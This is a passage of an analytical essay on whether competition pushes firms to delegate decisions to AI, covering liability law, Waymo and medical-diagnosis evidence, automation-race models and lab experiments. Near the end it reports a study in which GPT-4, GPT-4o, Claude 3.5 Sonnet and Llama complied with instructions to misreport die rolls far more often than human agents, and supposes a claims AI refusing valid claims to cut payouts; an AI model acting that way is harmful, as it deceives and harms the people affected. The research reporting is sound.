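### What ordinary law would have to do, and how to test the view

Narayanan and Kapoor think liability law and industry-specific rules already slow careless adoption, and that governments can strengthen both. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue against measures that restrict AI before anyone has shown harm, burden companies that did not directly cause it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. A statute that made insurers pay for wrongful refusals would avoid all three problems. It would also correct the calculation in the example by raising the insurer's share of the harm above 40%.

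But they concede that the United States is bad at this kind of lawmaking. They had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026, even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. Their argument for ordinary law is therefore partly an argument for a more effective government. They also concede that slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can misuse AI without first reorganising a company.

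Both views predict that firms will delegate more as AI gets better and cheaper, so growth in delegation does not favour either. They differ on where oversight will survive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms will keep oversight longest in markets where they pay for their own errors. Careful firms in those markets will keep their customers, and a costly failure at one firm will lead its competitors to add checks without being told to. If competition is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues believe, careful firms will lose business even in those markets, and firms will drop any checks they added after a scandal once a rival offers lower prices. Researchers could test this by comparing similar insurers in two states, one of which has made it easier to sue over wrongly refused claims. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that insurers in that state will keep more human review than those in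 the other, even if this makes their premiums slightly higher.

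## The view that restraint costs more than it protects

Some people accept that competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI and think the result is mostly good. If an AI system decides better than a person, requiring a person to approve its decisions costs money and may also cause mistakes. Pressure from rivals is then useful because it makes managers give up a worse way of deciding.

Whether this view holds in the two-insurer game depends on how much delegation damages public trust. Delegation left both firms worse off there because each firm's delegation lowered both payoffs by 1 through lost trust. If that loss were only 0.4, both would still delegate, but each would earn 3.2, compared with 3 under mutual restraint. Trust might rise if the AI system made fewer wrong refusals than the handlers. Both insurers delegate in all these cases, but they end up worse off than under mutual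 restraint only if each firm's delegation lowers both payoffs by more than 0.5.

### Diagnosis and driving

The evidence from medicine comes from Microsoft, which tested its own system, MAI-DxO. The company announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in the journal *Science*. Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, but MAI-DxO has to gather this information step by step.

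*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the case file answers only what it is asked and makes up plausible results for tests missing from the published case. Another model grades the diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests.

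The 2026 study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% right, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These were simulations, so they cannot show whether patients would have done better. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians, who in practice might refer a difficult case to a specialist. In the earlier version, all the patients were sick, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

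Other research has mostly found the same. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in which an OpenAI model beat physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. But HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possible ones, and a doctor who has to check the answer needs that list.

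Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles on real streets without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Sataua (2026) reported the comparison for *Fortune* in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, but Waymo did the analysis. It counted its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and human crashes from police records. Nearly half of the difference came from collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404.

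Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo says it lacks the public data to compare its cars with sober drivers or taxi drivers, though robotaxis most directly replace taxi drivers.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The researchers could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*,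 therefore limits its conclusions to the vehicles it covered, and Waymo's record is no evidence that its competitors' cars are safe.

The 82% figure may not even apply to other roads. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's earlier data came only from urban roads the company had already mapped, and the human benchmark behind the figure leaves out freeways. Price (2026), in *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo's average on city streets cannot show whether the state was right. A fault in shared software that makes one car misread a row of cones may affect the whole fleet, whereas a human's mistake is limited to one driver.

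### When a human check makes decisions worse

Neither comparison tests compulsory sign-off. Both set AI alone against people alone, while a sign-off rule combines them.

MAI-DxO gets 83 of 100 hard medical cases right and 17 wrong. A doctor who reviewed all 100 and corrected a third of the errors would fix nearly six. The review would still lower accuracy if the doctor also changed more than about six of the 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, which is only 7% of them. A doctor who would solve 36% of these cases alone could easily do that. If the system got 95 right, the same doctor would correct fewer than two errors, and spoiling just two correct diagnoses would make the review harmful. Reviewers therefore have to overrule AI more selectively as it improves. A reviewer who approves everything avoids the damage, but the hospital is then paying for a review that corrects nothing.

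This is a strong argument against making people approve every decision, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only some decisions, because the sum above counts all errors equally. If the six errors the doctor corrects would have killed the patients, and the six the doctor introduces lead only to unnecessary scans, the review is well worth having. A regulator can limit required checks to decisions where a mistake would be grave or hard to reverse.

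An average also doesn't show who is harmed by the remaining errors. Waymo's figures are reassuring here because people outside the cars benefited too. The company reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Insurance could easily turn out differently. Suppose an AI claims system makes 200 fewer wrong payments than the handlers did, but 100 more wrong refusals. It makes fewer mistakes overall but shifts losses from the insurer to its customers. That would help the insurer compete, just as a real improvement would.

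### What a country loses by holding back alone

Governments make a similar argument. A country that restrains its firms while others do not may lose productivity and influence, and the activity it worried about will continue abroad.

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made this case for Europe in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission. He attributes about 70% of the gap in output per person between the EU and the United States to lower European productivity. Europe largely missed the gains from the internet, and Draghi fears it will miss those from AI. He criticises precautionary laws that dictate business practices in advance, and counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved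 their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

The White House made the American case against restraint in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance and predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It treats slow adoption as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of good models, particularly in health care, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It would also steer federal AI funding away from states with AI rules it considers burdensome.

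Both documents make a reasonable case that a country loses by failing to build and use AI, but they say much less about what human oversight costs. Draghi notes that, outside the technology sector, European productivity grew about as fast as American productivity over two decades. He also blames a fragmented market, scarce venture capital and expensive energy. The EU's AI Act came into force only a month before his report, so it cannot explain a gap that began to widen in the 1990s. The American plan gives no estimate of what oversight costs either, and it lists a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the reasons firms adopt AI slowly. Some rules may therefore speed up adoption.

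The loss depends on what a rule requires. In the earlier invented example, AI could save up to $30 of staff time per claim. Requiring a two-minute glance would give up $2 of that, while requiring handlers to decide unaided would give up all of it. Draghi's worry about productivity therefore applies mainly to the second rule.

The value of a rule also depends on whether the activity it covers can move abroad. A company can train a model in another country, but it has to run a San Francisco taxi service in San Francisco. Suppose a rule prevents $10 million of harm and costs firms $4 million. If half of the work moves abroad and still harms the same people, the rule prevents $5 million of harm at a cost of $2 million. The rule is then worth keeping only if the country loses less than $3 million in wages, taxes and other benefits from the work that moved.

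The loss of influence is harder to estimate. The American plan's prediction is about who builds AI and sells it to the world, and a country can do both while requiring its own hospitals and insurers to check certain decisions. A government risks losing more influence if it limits the training of the most capable models. Even then, the argument applies only to a government acting alone, not to governments that agree on limits together.

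### Different rules as experiments

People who favour competition between jurisdictions add that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. The economist Friedrich Hayek described competition in 1968 as a "discovery procedure", a way to learn what no planner could know beforehand. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis had applied a similar idea to law in 1932, writing that a single state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. If every country adopted the same oversight rule and it did harm, no country without the rule would be left for comparison.

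The best-known example of this view comes from company law, where the legal scholar Roberta Romano disputed the idea that Delaware had won a race to the bottom. She argued that investors will pay less for shares in a company under bad law, so managers have a reason to choose good law. She pointed to studies in which share prices did not fall when companies moved their legal home. But those investors could see the law and sell their shares. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses treatment may never learn why, and probably did not choose the insurer. Competition for firms therefore shows which rules firms like, but somebody has to measure the harm to patients to find out which rules protect them.

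For driverless cars, this is only partly happening. IIHS researchers had to sort crash reports by hand, and they think the federal data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. A single city may also have too little data to judge safety. Waymo has driven 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta with no serious-injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so even cars no safer than people would have about a 15% chance of having none. Cities can learn much more by pooling comparable data than from their own data alone.

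Firms can also end an experiment early. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, two in California and the others in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order led Waymo to stop driverless freeway trips in all five, including the three outside the state. That may well have been prudent, but it removed the chance to compare California with states that had not imposed a ban.

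### What would make restraint worth its price

Waymo's figures suggest that we should expect roughly three more injury crashes for every million city miles that people drive instead of its cars. To be justified, a rule that kept the cars off city streets would have to prevent more harm than that, for instance by averting a rare software fault that would affect many cars at once. The effect of California's freeway order on crashes is unknown because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

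A human review rule is justified on safety grounds if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, after counting delays, wages and any work that moves to where the rule doesn't apply. This is most likely where reviewers know something the system does not, where the worst errors harm people who cannot protect themselves, and where the rule exempts routine decisions. It is least likely where AI is much more accurate than the reviewer and a wrong decision is easy to reverse.

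Someone who shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people will lose their influence could reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions to keep people in charge. But they would have to say how many extra injuries or missed diagnoses they would accept, and who should bear them.

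## Is delegating the best choice whatever rivals do? What formal models show

Delegating was the dominant strategy in the two-insurer game because of the payoffs invented for it. Economists who build formal models derive the payoffs from wages, prices and the cost of AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) does this for firms that replace workers with AI. It finds that competing firms automate more than is good for the firms themselves, even when all of them can see the harm coming.

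In their model, layoffs do harm by reducing sales. Workers are also customers, so people who are laid off have less to spend, and most of the money they stop spending would have gone to other firms. The model is about replacing workers, which a firm can do without delegating any decisions. Parts of the reasoning still apply to delegation, but the part about lost wages does not.

### How the model works

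Each of N identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. If the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, s is 0.7.

Automating a task also reduces spending on the industry's products by an amount ℓ. In the example, laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on those products, so ℓ = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

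Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs k × *a*, where k is the integration cost. If k is 1, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate and the last costs as much as a worker.

A firm keeps automating until automating the next task is no longer profitable. It keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N in lost sales, because the firms share the industry's revenue equally. It therefore stops when k × *a* equals s − ℓ/N, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. With five firms, that share is 0.7 − 0.07, or 63%.

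A single owner of all five firms would bear all the lost sales and would stop delegating at a share of (s − ℓ)/k, which is 35%. This joint optimum is the share that gives the firms the highest total profit.

Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount however many tasks the firm itself automates. Automating 63% of its tasks is therefore its best choice whatever the others do (a dominant strategy). The table shows one firm's gain, averaged over all its tasks, compared with the case where no firm automates.

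| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **This firm automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

When all five firms automate 63% of tasks, each saves 0.441 per task, spends 0.198 on integration and loses 0.221 in sales, for a net gain of 0.022. A firm gains 0.039 by moving from 35% to 63%, whether its rivals automate 35% or 63%. But if all five move, each ends up 0.039 worse off than if they had all stayed at 35%.

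Workers lose more than the firms do. Their income, including new jobs and benefits, falls by about a quarter when firms automate 35% of tasks and by 44% when they automate 63%. The joint optimum is best only for the firms. In this example, even someone who valued a dollar of workers' income at half a dollar of profit would want no automation.

But that calculation leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. The firms produce the same amount in every cell of the table, so when spending falls, customers get the same goods for less money, and part of what the firms lose goes to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss in an appendix when the lost spending is a real loss to the economy and when it turns up elsewhere. Anyone who values competition because it lowers prices will find this the weakest part of the model.

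### When the result weakens

The authors have softened their claims since they first published the paper. In the abstract of the March 2026 version, they wrote that more competition and better AI amplify the excess, and that of the remedies they considered, "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can" eliminate it. In the version of 21 November, more competition "can amplify" the excess and the other remedies "need not eliminate" it. These later claims are about what may happen under some conditions, several of which matter a good deal.

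One is how hard AI is to integrate. Suppose k, the cost of integrating the hardest task, falls from 1 to 0.3. All five firms then automate everything, but so would a single owner, because the saving of 0.7 exceeds the 0.35 in lost sales plus the integration cost of at most 0.3. The firms are no longer in a dilemma, although their workers have lost 70% of their income. In their revisions, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this as a problem of distribution. They recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, since reducing automation would no longer raise total profit.

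If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, each automated task would increase spending, and the firm automating it would get only a fifth of the benefit. Competing firms would then automate too *little*. The authors think this unlikely because laid-off workers have usually suffered large, lasting falls in income.

The size of the industry matters too. Workers may spend half of their income on a very broad sector, but they spend far less on insurance. If they spent 5%, ℓ would be 0.035, each firm would automate about 69% of its tasks, and the joint optimum would be about 67%. The gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to less than three. The rest of the lost spending would still hurt shops, landlords and restaurants, but an agreement among insurers would do little about it.

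Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, show that a different assumption can reverse the result. In their model, an AI system has to learn a job from the worker who does it, and the worker loses the job once the system is trained. This weakens the threat of dismissal, so the firm must pay more to keep the worker from shirking. Firms that pay only wages may therefore train AI more slowly, and adopt it less often, than would be efficient. A bonus for completing the training can remove the delay. Their example is Meta, which began recording employees' keystrokes and screens as training data in April 2026. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

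Both models could be right about different firms. A call centre that buys a finished AI system does not need its own staff to train it, but a firm may need its specialists to train the system if they know things that are not written down.

### A tax on automated tasks

A tax can make each firm account for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. In the five-firm example, a firm bears 0.07 of the 0.35 loss itself, so the tax should be the remaining 0.28 per automated task. That lowers the saving from 0.7 to 0.42, and the firm stops automating at 0.42 − 0.07 = 0.35, the joint optimum of 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm their decisions do to others.

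The firms might still oppose the tax. Each would pay 0.28 on 35% of its tasks, or 0.098 averaged over all of them, which would turn its gain of 0.061 into a loss of 0.037. They would be better off without the tax unless the government returned at least 60% of the revenue to them in payments that did not depend on how much each had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on the displaced workers, in which case only some of it would return to the firms, as sales.

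The tax can help even if its rate is not exact. If the government sets it at 0.14, half the right level, firms automate 49% of their tasks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax based on too low an estimate of the harm leaves part of that harm unpriced, and here half of the excess automation remains. But if the firms get the revenue back, they recover three quarters of the profit they lost by racing, because the last few excess tasks reduce profit the most. A tax of 0.56, twice the right level, would cut automation to 7% and leave the firms with as little profit as no tax at all.

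Most of the familiar alternatives work less well in the model. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the choice that earned most before the tax still earns most after it. A basic income paid to everyone raises sales by the same amount however many tasks any one firm automates. Giving workers shares does change the firms' choice, because workers spend part of the profits on the industry's products, but firms would automate 58% of tasks even if workers received all the profits.

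Retraining narrows the gap by raising the joint optimum. If laid-off workers recovered 65% of their income instead of 30%, the joint optimum would rise to 53% of tasks. Firms would automate about 67%, slightly more than before, and the gap would halve to 14 points. Someone who wants fewer layoffs and someone who wants each layoff to do less harm could reasonably disagree about whether this is a success.

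Existing US taxes instead encourage automation. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. It draws on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this difference leads firms to automate tasks that machines do barely better than people. Taxing labour less would reduce s and so discourage automation, much as a tax on automated tasks would.

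To collect an automation tax, the government has to know which tasks a firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy. A tax on delegated decisions would be harder to collect, because firms could avoid it by having a person nominally review what the AI decides.

### Why a promise among firms fails

If the five firms promise one another to automate only 35% of their tasks, the promise fails just as the two insurers' promise did. A firm that expects the others to keep the promise earns 0.061 by keeping it too and 0.100 by breaking it. Better information does not help, because every firm in the model already knows what the race to automate will do to sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most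 companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, and in the model such a prediction gives a rival no reason to wait.

A smaller group could restrain itself if it could bind its members. Four of the five firms would then agree to automate 42% each, because each would count the sales its automation costs the other members but not the sales it costs the fifth firm. Each member would gain 0.044, twice what it gets in the race. The fifth firm would still automate 63% and would gain 0.081, so every firm would want the agreement to exist but would prefer to be the one outside it.

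The paper also gives practical reasons to expect failure. Firms cannot see how much of their rivals' work is automated, so they cannot write an enforceable contract about it. When there are many firms, each does too little harm to any other to make negotiating worthwhile. And a firm cannot easily undo automation once it has paid for the system and dismissed the staff, so punishing it later does not repair the damage.

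Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, shows more generally when a promise is worthless. If defecting is a dominant strategy but all would be better off under joint restraint, a game played once can end only with everyone defecting. Dasdan supports this with computer-checked proofs and applies it to working hours, to explain why people still work far more than the 15 hours a week that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. Dasdan argues that AI development has the same structure if its payoffs meet those two conditions, which no proof can establish.

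### From layoffs to delegated decisions

We can apply the layoff model to delegation by replacing its harm with another, such as the loss of public trust in the two-insurer game. Let s be what a firm saves by delegating a decision, and let ℓ be what the whole industry loses from the resulting fall in trust. If trust falls by the same amount with each delegated decision, the formulas stay the same. Each firm delegates too much because it keeps all of the saving but bears only part of the harm.

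The estimate of ℓ does not apply here because it came from wages and spending. An insurer that delegates claims decisions to AI but moves its claims handlers to other work removes no wages from the economy. Payroll data do not measure the harm from lost trust, which may be small or even negative.

In the basic model, a firm that holds back does not lose customers either. All firms sell a fixed amount at the same price, so it only gives up savings. This differs from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect customers and investors to leave such firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas come closer to that argument in an extension where AI produces more per task than a worker, so a firm that automates more takes a larger share of the market. If AI produces 10% more and a firm earns revenue of 1 per task, each of the five firms automates about 70% of its tasks instead of 63%. The gains in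 market share cancel out when all firms automate more, so the joint optimum stays at 35%.

That last result depends on the assumption that customers spend a fixed total, so extra output only lowers the price. Where better service attracts new spending, firms could gain together by improving. For instance, faster claims handling might persuade more people to buy insurance.

The model also has no human reviewers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who find that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to oversee it properly. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who has stopped looking will have almost the same record as one who checks everything, so the employer will struggle to reward the right one. A firm might then give up real review even if it had no competitors.

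### People who stop checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how individual users, rather than firms, choose between checking AI's work and accepting it. A responsible user delegates safe tasks and checks the output when the stakes are high, while a delegating user accepts whatever looks good enough and gets more done.

Hila assumes that two users face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A user does best by delegating while the other checks, since the other's care keeps their shared information reliable. Hila chose these payoffs as plausible rather than estimating them from data, so the model cannot show that people face such a dilemma. It does offer an account of how careful people might give up checking.

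In Hila's formula, a person's benefit from delegating is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus an advantage from working as others do, which grows as more people delegate. As an invented example, suppose the effort is 0.5. When few people delegate, the quality is 0.9 and there is no extra advantage, so the benefit is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When everyone delegates, unchecked errors have reduced the quality to 0.6, but the advantage has risen to 0.8, so the benefit is 0.6/0.5 + 0.8 = 2.0. Each person now benefits more from delegating, although everyone's results are a third worse. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

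A claims department could get stuck in this way. If most handlers approve the AI's recommendations at a glance, managers will come to expect 200 claims a day, and a handler who reads the files will look slow. The system's fluent explanations add to the problem, because a wrong recommendation can read as convincingly as a right one. Hila argues that AI companies have an incentive to make their products seem trustworthy, which may be cheaper than making their output easy to check.

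Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable, because a minority who care about accuracy may keep checking, and organisations may impose audits, penalties and rules about disclosing sources. Watching colleagues use AI tends to draw people into delegating, but openly discussing when to check can create obligations that people feel bound to keep. Hila models this small-group case as a coordination game.

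Oversight has better prospects inside a firm than among users, because an employer can lower the daily target and pay handlers for finding errors, which would change the payoffs for the whole department at once. No insurer has that power over its rivals. But an employer will use it only if careful review is profitable, which depends on the competition between firms.

### Speed and safety in a race to build AI

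In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the University of Chicago economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model frontier AI companies competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of winning, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the result.

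In the model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when there are more firms, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Splitting one large laboratory into five would therefore make AGI arrive sooner and make a catastrophe more likely once it arrived.

They also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they keep racing even though they can expect to lose from AGI. A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100, AGI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 20%, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part. With two equal firms, each has an expected prize of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 and an expected loss of 20, so AGI is worth 20 to it. With five firms, the expected prize falls to 16 while the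 expected loss is still 20, so AGI is worth −4 to each.

A firm in the five-way race would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if it quits, it gives up the 16 and still faces most of the 20, because the other four carry on. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number in this example is four. In the full model, the risk also grows with the number of firms, so a crowded race is even worse.

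One firm's restraint can do more good in the Chicago model than in the layoff model. If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the layoff model, a firm that holds back doesn't change its rivals' best choice, which stays at exactly 63%. So racing at full speed is not a dominant strategy in the Chicago model, even though that model also describes a collective-action problem. However, it is hard for a company to make such a commitment believable.

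The policy advice also depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more computing power can make AGI safer because developers have enough to work on safety alongside capabilities. A government that restricted computing power in that case could increase the risk. The researchers also consider mergers and a public AI project, whose caution might encourage private firms to be more careful.

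Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model helps explain why AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the technology. A rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. The two insurers should have called for regulation for the same reason, which counts against the assumption that firms will always lobby for looser rules. A particular company's call for regulation may still be insincere, since a large company might also want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

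The model fits insurers and retailers poorly. An insurer that automates its claims a year after its rivals loses a year's savings, while a laboratory that comes second in a race to AGI may lose nearly everything. The pressure to cut safety spending should therefore be stronger among AI developers than among most firms that use their products.

### The assumptions that decide the result

Whether competition causes too much delegation depends first on who bears the harm. The table below uses the five-firm formulas again, with each delegated decision causing a harm of 0.35.

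| Who bears the harm | Each firm delegates | Best for the five firms | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that delegates | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| All five firms equally | 63% | 35% | 35% |
| People outside the industry | 70% | 70% | 35% |

The five firms have a common interest in a rule that limits delegation only when they all share the harm. Liability can move harm from the bottom row to the top row.

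The number of competitors matters mainly when there are few of them. In the layoff example, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, two firms automate 53%, five automate 63% and twenty automate 68%, and the share approaches 70% as more firms are added. Merging two insurers into one would therefore reduce automation much more than merging twenty into ten, which would change almost nothing. This is a poor argument for monopoly, however, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas fix how much each firm produces. Their monopolist cannot produce less in order to charge more, which is the usual objection to monopoly.

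Like the two insurers, the five firms can avoid the race if they compete repeatedly. A defector gains 0.039 in the first year and loses 0.039 in every later one, so the threat of a permanent race deters defection if, as before, each firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. The result is the same for any number of firms, as long as they notice a defection within the year. Dasdan points out that repeated play can sustain cooperation even when the parties observe one another imperfectly, provided they are patient enough and punish defectors effectively enough.

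Patience seems the easier condition for an established insurer to meet, since it expects to be in business for decades. A start-up with a year's money left may care much more about this year's profit. An AI company may too if it expects to win the race soon, because a threat about later years would then matter little to it.

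## How much firms delegate, and what they gain: experiments and market data

The gain from delegating is an assumption in formal models, but experimenters can measure it because they see who delegates and what each side earns. Market data are harder to interpret because most business surveys record whether a firm uses AI, and a firm can use AI every day without letting it make any decisions.

### Handing prices to an algorithm

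In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in two German laboratories act as firms. In each market, two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, they split the customers and each earned 120 per round. A firm that undercut its rival by charging 3 took every customer and earned 180. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, and each person played five games.

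In one experiment, a hundred people set all their own prices. Another hundred could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. The last hundred could adopt the same algorithm as an adviser and change its price in any round.

The algorithm had played against other algorithms and learned to keep prices high. It starts with a price of 4. If the rival undercuts it, it charges 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. Over two rounds, the rival earns 210 by undercutting it (180, then 30) and 240 by staying at 4.

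On average, 53% of people delegated when the choice was binding, and 82% adopted the algorithm when they could override it. Both shares fell as people gained experience. The table shows a firm's average earnings per round when delegation was binding.

| | Rival delegates | Rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm delegates** | 120 | 57 |
| **Firm sets its own prices** | 95 | 50 |

Firms earned more on average by delegating, whatever their rival did, so delegating was the dominant strategy by that measure. They earned most when both delegated, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. Customers lost out when both firms delegated, because they paid the highest price they would accept.

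People still delegated less over time, which Normann and colleagues attribute to how some delegators' opponents behaved. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one side had delegated, the other side undercut the algorithm, waited for it to return to a price of 4 and undercut it again. Both sides earned less as a result, but the delegator lost more. Delegators earned 21 per round against these opponents and 90 against the rest. Normann and colleagues conclude that many people will give up profit to beat a rival.

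By the last game, the average market price was 3.12 without the algorithm, about 2.7 where people could delegate fully, and about 2.2 where they could override it. People without the algorithm had slowly learned to keep prices up together. Those who could override it often ignored its advice, which prolonged the price wars.

The power to override the algorithm also made it harder for people to tell whether a rival was using it. When delegation was binding, people put the chance that their rival had delegated at 81% on average when the rival had done so, and at 38% when the rival had not. When people could override, those figures were 59% and 46%. This weakens any agreement that relies on firms noticing when a rival delegates.

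The algorithm in this experiment saved no wages, and it offered no speed advantage because each round waited for both players. The adoption rates therefore show how people feel about giving up control, but are little evidence of how many firms will delegate when delegating cuts their costs.

### Delegation and cheating

A firm may also gain from delegation because AI will do things that employees would refuse to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a game that makes lying profitable. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a person who saw a 2 could earn four cents more by reporting a 6.

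In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the machine:

| How the person reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

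Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can do so without explicitly asking for it. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine, and they cheated at almost the same rates.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. People asked both for about the same amount of cheating. When people asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%, but human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though obeying would have earned them more. The most reliable remedy was to end each instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. This is hard to do at scale because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating.

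Those models are now old, and the stakes were a few cents. But the experiment points to a check firms can lose without noticing. A manager who wants claims handlers to refuse valid claims has to tell them so, and some will object or talk to a journalist. If the manager instead gives a claims system the goal of lowering payouts, it may refuse valid claims without being told to.

A firm can also profit at other people's expense without cheating. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) cites a University of Oxford study of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber changed the algorithm that sets its prices in 2023. Fares then rose, but what drivers earned in an hour, after inflation, dropped from more than £22 to a little above £19. Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. If the figures are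 right, some of Uber's gain came from drivers and passengers.

### What business surveys count

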